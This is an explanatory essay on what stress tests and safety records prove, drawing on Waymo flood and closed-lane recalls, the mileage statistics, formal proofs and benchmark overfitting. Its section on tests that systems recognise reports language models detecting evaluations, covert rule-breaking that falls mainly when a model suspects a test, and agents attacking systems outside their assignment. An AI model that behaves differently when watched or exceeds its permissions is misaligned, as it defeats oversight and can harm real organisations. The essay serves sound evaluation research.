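A regulator that limits the risk of severe harm needs evidence that a system stays within the limit. Developers often offer a passed stress test as that evidence. Suppose a robotaxi stops correctly at all 50 flooded roads in a test. Its maker could base a modest claim on this result, or much bolder ones.

| Claim | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| The car coped with these 50 floods | An accurate record and a sound grader |
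| It would cope with similar floods | A random sample of floods that the developer has not used to improve the car |
| It rarely enters flood water in use | The failure rate in floods, and how often the cars meet floods |

Even if the 50 floods are a random sample, by the rule of three the failure rate in similar floods could be as high as 6%. That bound doesn't hold if the developer adjusted the software until it passed these floods.

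The failure rate in use also depends on exposure:

failures per mile = floods met per mile × share of floods in which the car fails.

If a car meets a flood once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure) and drives into the water 6% of the time, it enters flood water about once every 1.7 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a fleet of that size could enter flood water more than twice a week. The perfect test result would still be unsurprising with a 6% failure rate.

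A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If the maker says the car always stops for certain kinds of flood, and it drives into one of them, the claim is false.

### Where the 275 million miles come from

Driving on public roads directly measures how often driverless cars fail in use, but measuring rare failures this way requires driving an enormous distance. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

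In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, where Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile is q = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If the miles are independent, the rule of three gives the distance n that a car has to drive without a death for 95% confidence that it is no worse:

n ≈ 3/q = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive enough miles. Other goals take longer, but testing injury rates takes far fewer miles because injuries are common enough.

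| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

This is why researchers can already compare Waymo's injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not its deaths.

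The 275 million miles are a minimum that applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, but those miles included a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty, stationary Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because the human benchmark includes every death, whoever caused it.

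The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. In 2024 it was about 1.19, which would lower the required mileage to roughly 251 million miles.

### Updates and new conditions

The calculation assumes that the same car keeps driving in the same conditions, but developers change the software often. If a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week got an update every week and its record restarted each time, a week without a death would rule out only death rates above 75 per 100 million miles, about 69 times the human rate.

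Restarting the mileage count after every software update is too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged, but keeping all the old miles wrongly assumes that no update can make the car worse. A developer can rerun old incidents on the new version in simulation and argue that the earlier miles still count, but the evidence then depends partly on how realistic the simulator is.

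A self-driving car's safety record is also less informative when conditions change. Miles in dry weather give little information about storms, and a company that withdraws its cars whenever heavy rain is likely collects very few storm miles. Its record may show that the service is safe under that policy, but not that the cars can drive safely through a storm.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone. They recommend adding simulation, mathematical analysis and pilot studies, and having regulators revise their rules as evidence comes in. They accept that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go into public use.

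### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of testing. For example, a car's stopping distance, v² / 2a, grows with its speed v and shrinks with stronger braking a. Tests could not try every speed up to 11.1 metres per second, but the formula shows that a car travelling no faster than that, and braking at 6.9 metres per second squared or more, always stops within 9 metres of applying the brakes.

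On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs over 15 metres to stop, and the theorem, though still true, no longer applies to it.

An experiment with compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, shows both the strength and the limit of proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. One compiler, CompCert, came with a mathematical proof that its main translation steps are correct. They found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but none in the steps it did, even after about six years of computing time.

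A robotaxi company could prove that its software keeps a safe distance from every object it detects. It would have to test whether the cameras detect floods, because a proof would require a complete mathematical description of what floods look like, and nobody has one. For language models, even stating what to prove is difficult, because a developer would have to define "harmful help" exactly before proving that a model never gives it.

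### Flooded roads

Waymo's failures in 2026 give some evidence on whether fixing known failures also prevents similar ones. On April 20, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek. A test of whether the car could detect water would have missed the defect.

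In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall report, Waymo had used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was likely, and it was still developing the final remedy. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes the fix more broadly, as a software update. The interim fix reduced how often cars would meet a flood, but the recall report mentions no change in what a car does once it reaches the water.

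A month after the San Antonio incident, heavy rain fell on Atlanta. At least one Waymo stalled with water near its headlights, and a Waymo carrying a journalist drove through flooded roads several times on May 20 before leaving her stranded. Waymo paused service in six cities. It told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts and live conditions, and that it was adding software safeguards and limiting access to areas prone to flash floods.

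Downtown San Francisco had its wettest November 18 since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that, according to the mayor, at least five Waymos got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stood at an intersection for half an hour before staff moved it remotely. Waymo said it had monitored the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet. It suspended service at around 11 AM.

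In Atlanta, cars again drove into deep water, which is the clearest evidence that the interim fix was too narrow. San Francisco is harder to judge because the recall covered higher-speed roads, while the reported cars were mostly on city streets, and some may have stopped at the water as they should have. Even if a fix keeps cars from driving into water, they can still block traffic by stopping in flooded intersections.

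Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 AM on November 23, before the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). That was probably sensible, since it kept the streets clear for emergency crews. But with the service suspended, the storm provided no evidence about whether the cars can handle water.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has a longer history of fixing how its cars handle closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in which Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes another way, by driving between the cones.

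Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Freeway driving resumed on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29.

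Eleven more incidents followed between October 1 and November 9. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then issued another recall, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall on November 19.

News reports differ on when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, because some use the date the order was announced. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) modified Waymo's permit on November 11 and that the order became public on November 17. In *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), a DMV spokesman says the incidents behind the order happened on November 5, when three Waymos entered a construction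 zone, and November 6, when one tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every market on November 11, the day of the order.

The California DMV considered Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened even though similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective action. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

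Waymo says that the closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. It told Engadget that the recalls were standard steps in refining its technology as it expands to more complex driving (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence of safety in ordinary traffic but weaker evidence of safety around construction workers, because a car can drive past them at speed many times before it hits one.

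The June fix may have helped, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell. The reports list 13 entries for the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and there were 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, when the fleet was somewhat larger. The later rate per car per day was about 31% lower. Even if the events were independent, chance could produce this difference whether the true reduction was two thirds or zero. The events were not independent, since seven happened in one area on one day and one November incident involved three cars. Freeway miles driven would be a better basis for comparison than the number of cars.

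Waymo's handling of school buses may be another example. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car had already received the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

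### How many kinds of failure remain?

How much a fix helps depends on how failures are distributed. If one defect causes half of them, repairing it halves the failure rate. If failures are spread evenly across 1,000 rare situations, a company that fixes its system for the ten it has seen removes only 1% of the risk.

A simple estimate from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing helps to distinguish these cases. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly

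number of kinds seen exactly once / number of failures recorded.

Suppose a company has recorded 20 failures, and eight of them are each the only example of their kind. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 40%, so repairing every known kind would leave a large share of the risk. If every kind has appeared several times, the known kinds probably cover most failures in use. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds. For example, Waymo's closed-lane failures are one kind if the category is "entered a construction zone", but two if passing a ramp sign and driving between cones count separately.

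Engineers can test whether a fix generalises by setting aside some of the known variations before they start developing it. They might develop the fix on road closures marked by cones and barrels, then test it on closures marked by parked trucks or a handwritten sign. If the fix works only on the first group, it is probably too specific.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also pass because it behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen built diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and switched on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University measured two of the models on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the legal limit. US regulators made the deception public in 2015.

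Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They scored how well each model told the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92.

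Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if that changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

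Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that a situation was artificial, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of recognition is probably higher than 13%. All these measurements date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models, which may be better at recognising tests.

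A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

### Realistic tests can reach real systems

Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by giving it realistic files, websites and tools, but this realism also makes mistakes in the test set-up more dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into real organisations' systems.

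A developer has to test the boundary around an agent before testing the agent. The boundary must not depend on the agent's good behavior, and someone outside the test needs to watch for activity beyond the boundary and be able to stop everything at once. An agent that treats everything around it as simulated may take less care, so testers shouldn't assume that it will act differently toward a real company than toward a practice target.

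The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied this kind of overreach in a full simulation. TNW reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own test of overreach, where Astra never exceeded its permission and Sol often did.

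The two tests used different tasks, so both results could be correct, but neither is a good estimate of how often Astra would exceed its instructions in general.

### When the test becomes the target

Once developers train a system on a test, its score can rise without much improvement elsewhere. Suppose a system could face 10,000 situations and fails in 2,000 of them. A public test contains 100 of these situations, and the system fails in 20. If the developer repairs only those 20, the test score rises from 80% to 100%, while the success rate across all 10,000 situations rises from 80% to 80.2%.

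In practice, repairs often carry over to other cases. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two long-used image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old ones. A well-known test can therefore remain useful for comparing systems even when its scores overstate how well they would do on new cases.

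Keeping test scenarios secret until after the test prevents developers from fixing only the cases that will be tested. The scenarios gradually lose their value, because developers learn something about what works from every published score. The tester can replace a share of them each year and publish the old ones so that developers can learn from their failures. The scenarios have to stay within the published operating conditions, or a developer could fairly object that it never claimed its system could handle them.

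Independent testers also choose conditions that a developer may overlook or avoid, as the researchers in West Virginia did by driving the cars on a road. They need enough access, because a laboratory that can send a model only a few hundred requests may miss a failure and report a clean result.

### Evidence after release

Some failures appear only in use, so a developer can release a system in stages and watch for them. At about 1,000 miles per car per week, 50 robotaxis drive 50,000 miles a week. If an update causes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles, the 50 cars have about a 95% chance of making that error at least once within six weeks. In a fleet of 4,000, the same update would cause about 40 errors a week. A staged release can still miss an overload, as other small tests can.

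Incident reports show whether an old failure has returned. From Waymo's recall reports, outsiders can compare the closures in Phoenix with those in the Bay Area and see which repairs came between them. The reports would be more useful if they also included near misses, which are more common than crashes and can reveal a defect earlier.

Such reports can also show that a safety case no longer holds. If a company argues that its weather controls keep cars out of deep water, it must reconsider that argument after even one car ends up in water up to its headlights, even if nobody was hurt and the injury rate is still low.

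### Do stress tests predict failures in use?

Car crash tests show that a stress test can predict harm on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared its ratings with deaths in real crashes. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with the best rating in its original side-impact test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst rating. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars with a good rating in the frontal test had a 46% lower risk of death. Researchers could measure this because many models had undergone the same test and thousands of people had crashed in them.

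Bank stress tests have a more mixed record. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test had examined whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia ran out of short-term funding.

Few published studies follow AI systems from a stress test to their failures in use. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots comes close, and its results with simulated patients did not predict how badly real people would do. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare dangerous answers against a larger set of generated prompts. This is a useful check of the method, but it does not show what happens with real users.

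A proper study would record the test scores of many versions before release, then count failures per million uses in the months afterwards. It would have to account for unreported failures and for changes in users and safeguards. Developers already have much of this data. They could start by publishing a forecast with each release, such as no more than five wrong refunds per million requests, and then publishing the actual count six months later.
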